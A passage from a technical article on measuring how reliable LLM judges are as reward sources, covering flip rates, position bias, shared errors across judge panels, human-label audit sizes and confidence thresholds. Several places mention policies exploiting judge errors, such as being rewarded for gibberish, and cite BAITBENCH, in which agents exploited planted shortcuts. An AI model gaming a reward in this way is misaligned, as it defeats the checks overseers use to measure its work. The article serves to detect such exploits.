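*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran this test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 questions, each with two good answers of similar quality. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the questions fell into two groups, with about half averaging 2.9% and the rest 23.6%. Both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge questions and role-play. On coding questions, their rates were 39% and 22%, respectively. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%. Each category had only two to four questions,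 so these differences are weak evidence at best.

Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in how the provider runs the models. But the calls showed the two answers in random order, so some of the flips may come from position bias. A cleaner test would keep the order fixed and examine swaps separately.

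Averaging several calls reduces the reward noise caused by random flips. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 calls matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. On the less stable questions, even 50 calls weren't enough for that. Teams can also compare how much scores vary between outputs with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same output. Rescoring accounted for 45% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores. The share would probably be higher within a GRPO group, where all the outputs answer the same prompt.

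A judge can pass this test and still be useless in a particular domain. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. Nine people also scored the answers, and the correlation between LLaMA's scores and their average was 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 in mathematics.

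Unstable scores can't explain the result in mathematics. Only eight of the 300 answers received varying scores, so LLaMA must have repeated itself exactly on at least 52 of the 60 mathematics answers. Disagreement among the people can't explain it either, because their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Qwen repeated itself slightly less often, 92.3% of the time, but its correlation with people in mathematics was 0.506. Anyone who chose the more consistent judge would have chosen the worse one for mathematics. (All the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact correlations may not carry over to better answers.)

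### Changes that should not matter

Swapping the order of two answers exposes the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in highly repeatable judges. Recording which answer won each time is useful, as well as how often the verdict changed. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met exactly the same requirements, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both picked a winner in almost every call. Llama chose the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen chose the same position in both orders for 32 pairs and the same answer in both orders for 27.

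If the training pipeline judges every pair in both orders, position bias cancels out and the result is a tie. Swapping the order doesn't remove a stable preference for one of two equally good answers, so that preference still affects the reward.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applies the swap test to LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, and four MiniMax models changed theirs on 12–15%. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957, so on this benchmark a test without labels ranked the judges almost as well as the labels did. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong in at least one order.

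Rewording the grading instructions can also change a judge's verdict. When Yagubyan rewrote them without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built an open-source tool at the RAND Corporation that automates many of these tests. One model rewrites each response, for instance by altering the spacing, paraphrasing it or making it longer. Another model checks the rewrite, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The tool can also reverse whether a response is acceptable, in which case the judge's verdict should change. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one:

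| Change to the text | Student essays (PERSUADE) | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Security misuse (FORTRESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated calls | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Right verdict reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout usually do more damage than changes in wording. The table only partly supports this. A judge that was wrong about the original response also scores badly on the altered one if it gives the same verdict. The row for unchanged text appears to use the same measure, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the essays, judges scored about as well after layout changes as they did on unchanged text, which suggests that their difficulty was in matching an exact grade from 1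 to 6. Layout changes do seem to have lowered scores on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered them more than layout changes did.

Most of these tests had only about ten items. A score of 70% on ten items could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so the scores are too imprecise to map any judge's reliability. A team using the tool should generate far more items and compare each verdict with the judge's own verdict on the original text.

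### Pairs with a known answer

A judge could be stable under all of these changes and still prefer bad answers. To test for that, a team needs pairs whose right verdict it knows. The simplest pair is an answer and an exact copy of it, for which the right verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between copies "dark current", a term for the signal that a light sensor gives in darkness.

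They recommend reporting the results separately for each type of input. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 calls where both answers were blank. Pooling the results gives a false preference rate of 67%, although the fault affects only blank answers. The fault would not matter in a pipeline that removes blank outputs before judging.

A judge that always answered "tie" would pass the copy test. Usami and colleagues therefore added a matched test, in which the judge compares the same good answer with a worse one. They ran two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, on 102 tasks from the benchmark RewardBench 2, with neutral and with strict instructions. Neither judge ever preferred a copy. Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 82% of the time with neutral instructions but only 59% with strict ones, and Qwen3.6-35B went from 87% to 79%. The researchers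 had required the lower end of the confidence interval for this rate to reach 75%. Both judges missed this under strict instructions, though Qwen3.6-35B did so by only half a point.

Over 204 comparisons, the strict instructions raised Qwen2.5-32B's ties from 1 to 67 but cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16. When it picked a winner, it was right 88% of the time, up from 83%. Since ties harm GRPO less than wrong rankings do, a team might reasonably prefer the strict version.

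A judge can also do well overall but poorly in one domain. In a larger test with 485 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B never preferred a copy and, with strict instructions, picked the better answer in 80% of comparisons. On tasks that required following precise instructions, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 (38%). Ties count as failures here, so it may not have usually preferred the worse answer, but it would be a poor source of rewards for those tasks.

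The RewardBench 2 comparisons still depend on the benchmark's labels. Pairs made by inserting a defect into a correct answer don't need them. Usami and colleagues created 96 small programming items, each with a correct program, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one. They verified the programs on every allowed input. All three judges they tested judged every equivalent pair a tie, in both orders. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b chose the correct program over the faulty one 95–100% of the time, versus 87–91% on the RewardBench 2 comparisons. Simple constructed pairs can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is on ordinary outputs.

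The Judge Reliability Harness does something similar with records of AI agents at work. The researchers edited 16 records so that they broke the rubric and 16 so that they satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of the good records and 5 of the bad ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 good and 2 bad. Both have a J of 0.63, but Claude accepted more bad records, which is the error a policy could exploit. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each accepted 15 good and 2 bad, for a J of 0.81. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations, so generated defects need checking before use.

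It is hard to find a small edit that is certain to make a story worse, but scrambling its words certainly does. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used scrambled stories to check each judge's competence before interpreting its preferences. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story to the scrambled version in at least 80% of 60 pairs, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. They tested seven models from two families, all with about 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of training.

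All seven models passed when asked which story was "better", scoring 88–100%. When asked which was "more creative", only the two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, passed. The other five scored 13–48%, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on "better". A policy trained with the "more creative" question could have been rewarded for gibberish.

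Given a story written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt, even the judges that passed picked the right one only 50–70% of the time. A policy trained on their verdicts could learn to produce the same good story for every prompt.

### Agreement between judges

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one judge is wrong at least 15% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this logic to verdicts with more than two options. The method goes through the possible mixes of right answers and checks whether all the judges could reach a required accuracy. If no mix allows this, at least one judge falls short.

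In an example with 25 comparisons, this method proved that GPT-4, a panel of people, or both had below 50% accuracy on at least one type of verdict, but it couldn't show which. It also can't prove that judges are right when they agree, because they may all be making the same mistake. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, but with people at only 0.28 and 0.34.

Agreement among judges would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad outputs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 0.8% of bad outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all made the same mistakes, all three would accept 20%.

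A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Let $e_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ is wrong about an output and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error of $n$ judges is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

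For $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth, or its effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.44$, nine judges count as about two independent votes (9/4.52). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number of votes can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2.3 here.

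*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the source of the 0.44 correlation, which was measured with nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Kohli also tested the judges on three sets of questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the gold label. On these sets, the nine judges together were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. In one set, all nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

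On that set, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets and on RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a team without gold labels can't tell which judge is best. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The two most correlated judges, at 0.60, were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the shared mistakes are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagreed on. But even where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

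The effective number of votes doesn't predict whether the majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, counting tied votes as wrong:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
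| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate because each of its three judges was so accurate. Their agreement added little to what one of them could have provided alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the same judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A panel that works in one domain therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

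Calling one judge several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues formed juries this way and found error correlations of 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar. At a correlation of 0.95, five calls are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Across all the juries of repeated calls, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points, while predictions that included the correlation were typically off by less than one. Juries of different models also did worse than predicted under independence.

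Teams can measure shared mistakes without human verdicts by planting errors. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed numbers or names in true claims and showed the altered claims to three small judges without source text. All three judges accepted the same claim 3.13 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent when a number was wrong, and 18.13 times as often when a name was wrong. The correlations between the judges' mistakes were similar for numbers (0.40) and names (0.37), so the ratio for names is probably larger because each judge made fewer mistakes, rather than because the judges were more likely to make them together.

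Sending cases to a stronger check only when the judges disagree would miss all of these errors. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference text, they no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims. For factual claims, giving the judges a source to check can help far more than adding another judge.

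## How many human labels an audit needs

None of these cheap checks shows how often the judge is right about the policy's ordinary outputs. Finding out takes human labels on a sample of them, and a sample gives only an estimate. Suppose reviewers label 50 outputs in one domain as good and 50 as bad. The judge accepts 30 of the good ones and 22 of the bad ones, so its TPR is 0.60, its FPR is 0.44 and J is 0.16. The standard error of J, which measures how much the estimate varies from one random sample to the next, is

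$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{good}}} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{bad}}}}$$

The standard error here is about 0.099. The 95% confidence interval for J extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about −0.03 to 0.35. A judge that guesses at random or one with a J of 0.3 could have produced this result. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error. With the same rates, the interval would then be about 0.06 to 0.26, which excludes chance but still indicates a weak judge.

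If the true J is 0.16, an audit with 50 good and 50 bad outputs has about a 37% chance of producing a confidence interval for J that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 of each. Auditing a better judge takes fewer labels. If the judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40, so that J is 0.40, 50 of each gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.58.

Having few examples of the rarer kind of output limits an audit's precision. The poetry audit in the introduction had 180 good poems and 20 bad ones, and its interval for J runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The 20 bad poems account for 90% of the variance. Splitting 200 labels evenly between good and bad poems would narrow the interval to about −0.08 to 0.08.

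The formula fails when the judge makes no mistakes in the sample. If the judge accepts none of 50 bad outputs, the formula gives the FPR a standard error of zero, yet a judge with a true FPR of 6% would get this result about 5% of the time. A policy could still find and exploit those errors. The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the data, has the same flaw, because every resample also contains no mistakes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, based on simulations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels.

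Real audits produce intervals that include chance too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers (95% intervals in brackets):

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) |
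| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) |

In biology, both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. A team that audited Mistral Large on Qwen's answers and then used it to train Gemma 3 would have trusted a reward that may be no better than chance. This is another reason to audit the policy's own outputs.

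### Mapping twenty domains at once

A map of 20 domains needs 2,000 labels at 100 per domain, or 8,000 at 400 per domain. Testing more domains also makes it more likely that the judge will look reliable in at least one by luck. Suppose the judge is no better than chance in any domain. Each 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The team would then train on a useless reward in that domain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of judges' errors, reports results for 22 subsets of data without correcting for multiple comparisons, and lists the omission among its limitations.

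The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of domains. For 20 domains, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for the judge with a J of 0.16 would run from −0.14 to 0.46, and restoring the original width would take about 2.4 times as many labels. Arawjo considers this correction too strict where the comparisons share items, but the domains in a map usually don't share any.

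It is often cheaper to re-audit only the domains that narrowly passed, using fresh labels. A judge with a J of zero would pass both audits by chance about once in 1,600 attempts.

Partial pooling makes better use of the labels a team already has. Among 20 noisy estimates, the highest is probably too high and the lowest too low, so the method moves each one towards the average of all the domains:

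$$\tilde{J}_d = w_d \hat{J}_d + (1-w_d)\bar{J}, \qquad w_d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_d^2}$$

Here $\hat{J}_d$ is the estimate for domain $d$, $\bar{J}$ is the average over domains, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values across domains, which the team estimates from the data. Suppose the average is 0.45 and $\tau$ is 0.15. The domain with an estimate of 0.16 from 100 labels gets a weight of 0.70 and a pooled estimate of 0.25. With 400 labels, the weight would be 0.90 and the pooled estimate 0.19.

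Pooling estimates across domains makes them more accurate on average, but it makes a domain where the judge is unreliable look better than it is. The estimate for fiction shouldn't rise because the judge does well on code and mathematics. It is safer to pool only among similar domains, and to require that a domain's own interval excludes zero before training on its rewards.

### Which outputs to label

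A simple random sample may contain only a few outputs from a rare domain. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and labelling a set number from each. For example, *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, using five framings of each request, from openly improper to harmless. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused.

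Three people then independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each framing. The researchers also balanced the sample across the tested models, types of misconduct, scientific fields and users' intentions. Three responses had failed to generate, which left 997. The majority label was used as the gold label. "Fleiss' kappa" in the table is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Framing | Fleiss' kappa among the three people | Judge's raw agreement with the majority | Judge's kappa with the majority |
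|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.62 | 87.5% | 0.62 |
| Overt | 0.90 | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Covert | 0.66 | 77.7% | 0.55 |
| Most covert | 0.90 | 96.5% | 0.91 |
| Benign | 0.84 | 99.0% | 0.87 |

The weak result on covert prompts isn't visible in the pooled kappa of 0.857. That kappa is also too high for a calculation with only two possible verdicts, because 90.8% raw agreement would then limit it to about 0.82. Benign prompts had their own pair of verdicts, so the calculation probably used all four, which would raise kappa because the judge never confused the two pairs.

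Agreement was lowest on the two human-written framings, which often ask for advice. Claude Fable 5 rewrote these prompts as requests for something concrete, such as a finished table, and compliance with those requests is probably easier to recognise. A team that labelled only the most covert prompts, assuming they were the hardest to judge, would have missed the low agreement on the human-written ones.

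With about 200 labels, the 95% interval for agreement on covert prompts is roughly 72% to 84%. The same audit is too small to measure agreement reliably for each of the ten types of misconduct, because each framing has only about 20 responses per type, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Overall agreement also depends on how common each stratum is in training. Weighting the strata equally gives about 91%. If 80% of the training prompts were benign and the other framings made up 5% each, the correct weighted average would be 97%.

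Teams can also stratify by the judge's verdict, which helps them find enough bad outputs. Suppose the judge accepts 800 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers label 100 of the accepted outputs and 100 of the rejected ones. They find 10 bad outputs among the accepted ones and 60 among the rejected ones. Each accepted output in the sample represents eight in the full set, and each rejected one represents two. The full set therefore contains about 80 bad outputs that the judge accepted and 120 that it rejected, for an FPR of 0.40. Using the unweighted counts, 10 out of 70, would give an incorrect FPR of 0.14.

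Audits of difficult cases are harder to correct. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and two judges decided whether each run had exploited one. The judges agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs. People labelled 31 runs that the researchers had chosen for being difficult, and especially for dividing the judges. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched 19 of 25 human labels (76%). The researchers say they don't treat this as an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

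The team can't estimate the judges' overall accuracy from disputed runs alone. Exactly one of the two judges is right on each disputed run, so their average accuracy on those runs is always 50%, however accurate they are on the rest. To estimate overall accuracy, the team would need random samples of both agreed and disputed runs, with the results weighted by each group's share of all runs (93.6% agreed, 6.4% disputed).

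The published counts imply that the judges disagreed on only two of the 25 usable cases. They agreed on the other 23, but the human label contradicted both judges in five of those. An audit of disputes alone would have missed all five. Targeted audits are good for finding errors that a policy might exploit, but their error rates shouldn't be included in the reliability map.

### Combining human labels with judge scores

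A team usually has thousands of judge scores and only a few hundred human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the difficulty: the labels alone give a noisy estimate, and the scores alone give a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them to estimate an average, such as the share of a policy's outputs that are good:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{lab}})$$

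Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the labelled outputs that people call good, $\hat{p}_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of them that the judge accepts, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the share it accepts in the large unlabelled set. Suppose people call 60% of 200 labelled outputs good, while the judge accepts 72% of them and 70% of 10,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of good outputs than the unlabelled set, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls to 58%.

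$\lambda$ controls how much the judge's scores count. The original method fixes it at 1, while the PPI++ refinement chooses the value that minimises the estimate's variance. If the judge's scores don't help predict the human labels, this value is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Most versions assume that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on labels already collected, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though some newer ones allow such dependence.

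The number of labels this saves depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge scores, each human label is worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{b(1-b)J^2}{a(1-a)}$$

labels used alone, where $b$ is the share of good outputs and $a$ is the share that the judge accepts. In the introduction's example, a label is worth 3.6 labels in code explanation, 1.2 in medical advice and exactly one in poetry. The method therefore saves the most labels in the domains where the judge is already good. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers it worthwhile from a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 and considers a judge too poor to use below 0.2. The medical judge, at 0.17, fails this test.

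Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can save more labels than this from a random sample of yes-or-no verdicts. They also showed that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts match the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's outputs are good. In that case, the judge's scores can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even if there are millions of scores.

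For example, if 950 of 1,000 outputs are good and the judge is right about 950 of the 1,000, it makes 50 mistakes, as many as there are bad outputs. If it makes all 50 by accepting bad outputs, it accepts everything, and its verdicts carry no information. Its verdicts are most informative if it makes all 50 by rejecting good outputs. It then accepts 900 outputs, all of them good, and rejects 100, half of them good.

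The original variance was 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The remaining variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, so one label now gives as much precision as 0.0475/0.025 = 1.9 labels did before. In general, the limit is $2b$, where $b$ is the share of outputs that are good, so it is below two unless every output is good.

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the policy, and reaches four if the judge makes half as many. Early in training, when many of the policy's outputs are bad, even a mediocre judge may make fewer mistakes than the policy. As the policy improves, its share of good outputs can exceed the judge's accuracy, and prediction-powered inference then saves few labels.

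Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on the exam benchmark MMLU. A human label combined with the judge's labels was worth less than two human labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When they treated the 57 MMLU subjects as strata, a label was worth more than two in six subjects with Claude judging GPT-4, and in one subject with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model. It assumes uniform random sampling, and its limit may not hold for tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform.

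All of this concerns the quality of the policy's outputs, which tells a team whether training is working. It doesn't replace the labels needed to estimate J. It might seem possible to estimate J once, on any model's outputs, and then calculate the share of good outputs from the judge's acceptance rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Dividing by J magnifies every error. At a J of 0.4, an error of two percentage points in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by five. In Fiedler's biology test, applying error rates measured on one model's answers to the other model's answers reversed their ranking, with high apparent confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can use separate TPRs and FPRs for different kinds of output, but a team still needs labels to estimate those rates.

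### Using other models to choose the sample

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models' scores to choose which items people should label. The method computes how well the judge agrees with several other models over the whole set, then draws 20 random samples of the size the labeling budget allows and computes the same agreement within each. People label the sample whose agreement is closest to that of the whole set, on the assumption that the judge's agreement with people will also be typical there.

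Tests of the method used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of story quality and medical text, and allowed 5 to 50 labels. The method's estimates of agreement had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from a random sample, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example, 25 labels gave an estimate as accurate as 50 randomly sampled ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour for an expert, this saved $1,041.67.

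A team that runs a single audit can expect less than these averages suggest. After averaging the errors over 40 trials, Unell and colleagues found that their method beat random sampling in 83.8% of comparisons. In individual trials, it beat random sampling only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels it did no better than chance.

Metric Match is mainly useful for very small audits, which are too imprecise for most decisions about training. With 10 good and 10 bad outputs, the margin of error for a J of 0.16 is about ±0.43, and reducing it by a fifth wouldn't change the conclusion. The researchers tested correlations and similar measures, not J, and aimed for a better single estimate rather than a valid confidence interval. The method can also fail if the models share mistakes that people don't make, because a sample with typical agreement among the models may then have unusual agreement with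 people.

### When experts disagree

More labels reduce the random error in J, but they don't correct wrong labels. Suppose half the outputs are good, and each reviewer mislabels a share $e$ of them at random, independently of the judge. The measured value is then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,J$$

If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, a judge with a true J of 0.80 would have a measured J of 0.64. The majority vote of three independent reviewers would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the measured J would be about 0.76.

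Even so, having three reviewers label each output is often inefficient. With 300 labels, a team can label 300 outputs once or 100 outputs three times. At a 10% error rate, labelling 300 outputs once gives a stronger test of whether J is above zero, because the larger sample more than makes up for the noisier labels. Random mislabelling shrinks J towards zero but can't make a useless judge look useful. To measure how good the judge is, though, the team needs repeated labels to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the reviewers. A sensible compromise is to label every output once and have several experts label a random subset.

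This reasoning fails if the reviewers and the judge make the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, because the measured J is then too high.

Experts may also disagree because the question has no single right answer. On the covert prompts in *SciIntBench*, all three human raters agreed on only 77% of responses. The judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.55, lower than the raters' kappa with each other (0.66). Comparison with a majority usually gives a higher kappa, so the judge seems to add mistakes of its own. An audit can separate the judge's mistakes from disagreement among experts by reporting the judge's accuracy on unanimous cases and the share of cases where experts were split.

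Averaging the experts' scores, as Unell and colleagues did, hides their disagreements. A story that one reader rates 1 and another rates 5 gets the same average as a story that both rate 3. If experts still disagree over which of two outputs is better, the gold label should be a tie. Otherwise, a judge that always sides with one group of experts would train the policy to share that group's taste.

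## Letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low

An audit gives each domain a single J, but a judge's verdicts within a domain aren't equally reliable. In the introduction's example, the judge was right about 70% of the medical answers. It might be right about 90% of one half and guessing on the other. If its confidence distinguishes the two halves, a team can keep the reliable verdicts and have the judge abstain on the rest, which raises accuracy but reduces coverage.

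### Measuring confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the simplest measure of a judge's confidence is the probability it gives to its verdict. If "A" gets 0.8 and "B" gets 0.2, the judge prefers A with a confidence of 0.8. A team without access to these probabilities can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposed an alternative called Simulated Annotators. The judge is given five examples of one person's preferences and predicts which of two new answers that person would choose. It repeats this with examples from four other people. The judge then picks the answer with the higher average probability across the five people and uses that average as its confidence. This confidence falls towards 0.5 when the simulated people disagree.

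To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

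A low ECE isn't enough for abstention, as the introduction's poetry judge showed. A measure called AUROC captures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. Jung and colleagues report these values on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences (ECE first, then AUROC):

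| Judge | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.095 / 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 / 0.581 | 0.306 / 0.505 | 0.058 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.075 / 0.632 |

These judges are old, but their results are still useful. All three were badly overconfident by the two simpler measures, and Mistral-7B tended to assign slightly higher probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Simulated Annotators more than halved the calibration error for every judge.

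The method's name may overstate what it does, though. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human preferences in the examples with coin flips, GPT-4-turbo's ECE was still only 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement didn't depend on real preferences. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking several times with different examples, which teams could do without labels from several people.

### Choosing a threshold

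Next, the team has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung and colleagues' procedure works like this:

1. Collect a calibration set of pairs from the same source as the pairs the judge will later score, with the majority human preference for each. Their main experiments used 500 pairs.
2. Run the judge on every pair and record its verdict and confidence.
3. Start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999. Keep only the verdicts with at least that confidence, and count how many disagree with people.
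4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
5. If the bound is within the permitted error rate α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

If the judge makes $k$ errors in $n$ retained verdicts, the bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

$$\hat{R}^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

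Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ verdicts when each is wrong with probability $R$, and δ is the permitted risk that the bound is too low.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and a threshold retains 200 verdicts, of which 10 (5%) are wrong. If the true error rate were 7.6%, a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer errors about one time in ten. The upper bound is therefore 7.6%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. It would have passed with up to 14 errors.

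The team then tries a looser threshold, which retains 250 verdicts with 20 errors. The observed error rate is 8%, but the bound is 10.7%, so this threshold fails and the team returns to the previous one. If the team had wanted at most 5% errors, that threshold would have failed too, even though exactly 5% of its 200 verdicts were wrong.

Jung and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the chosen threshold $\hat{\lambda}$ satisfies

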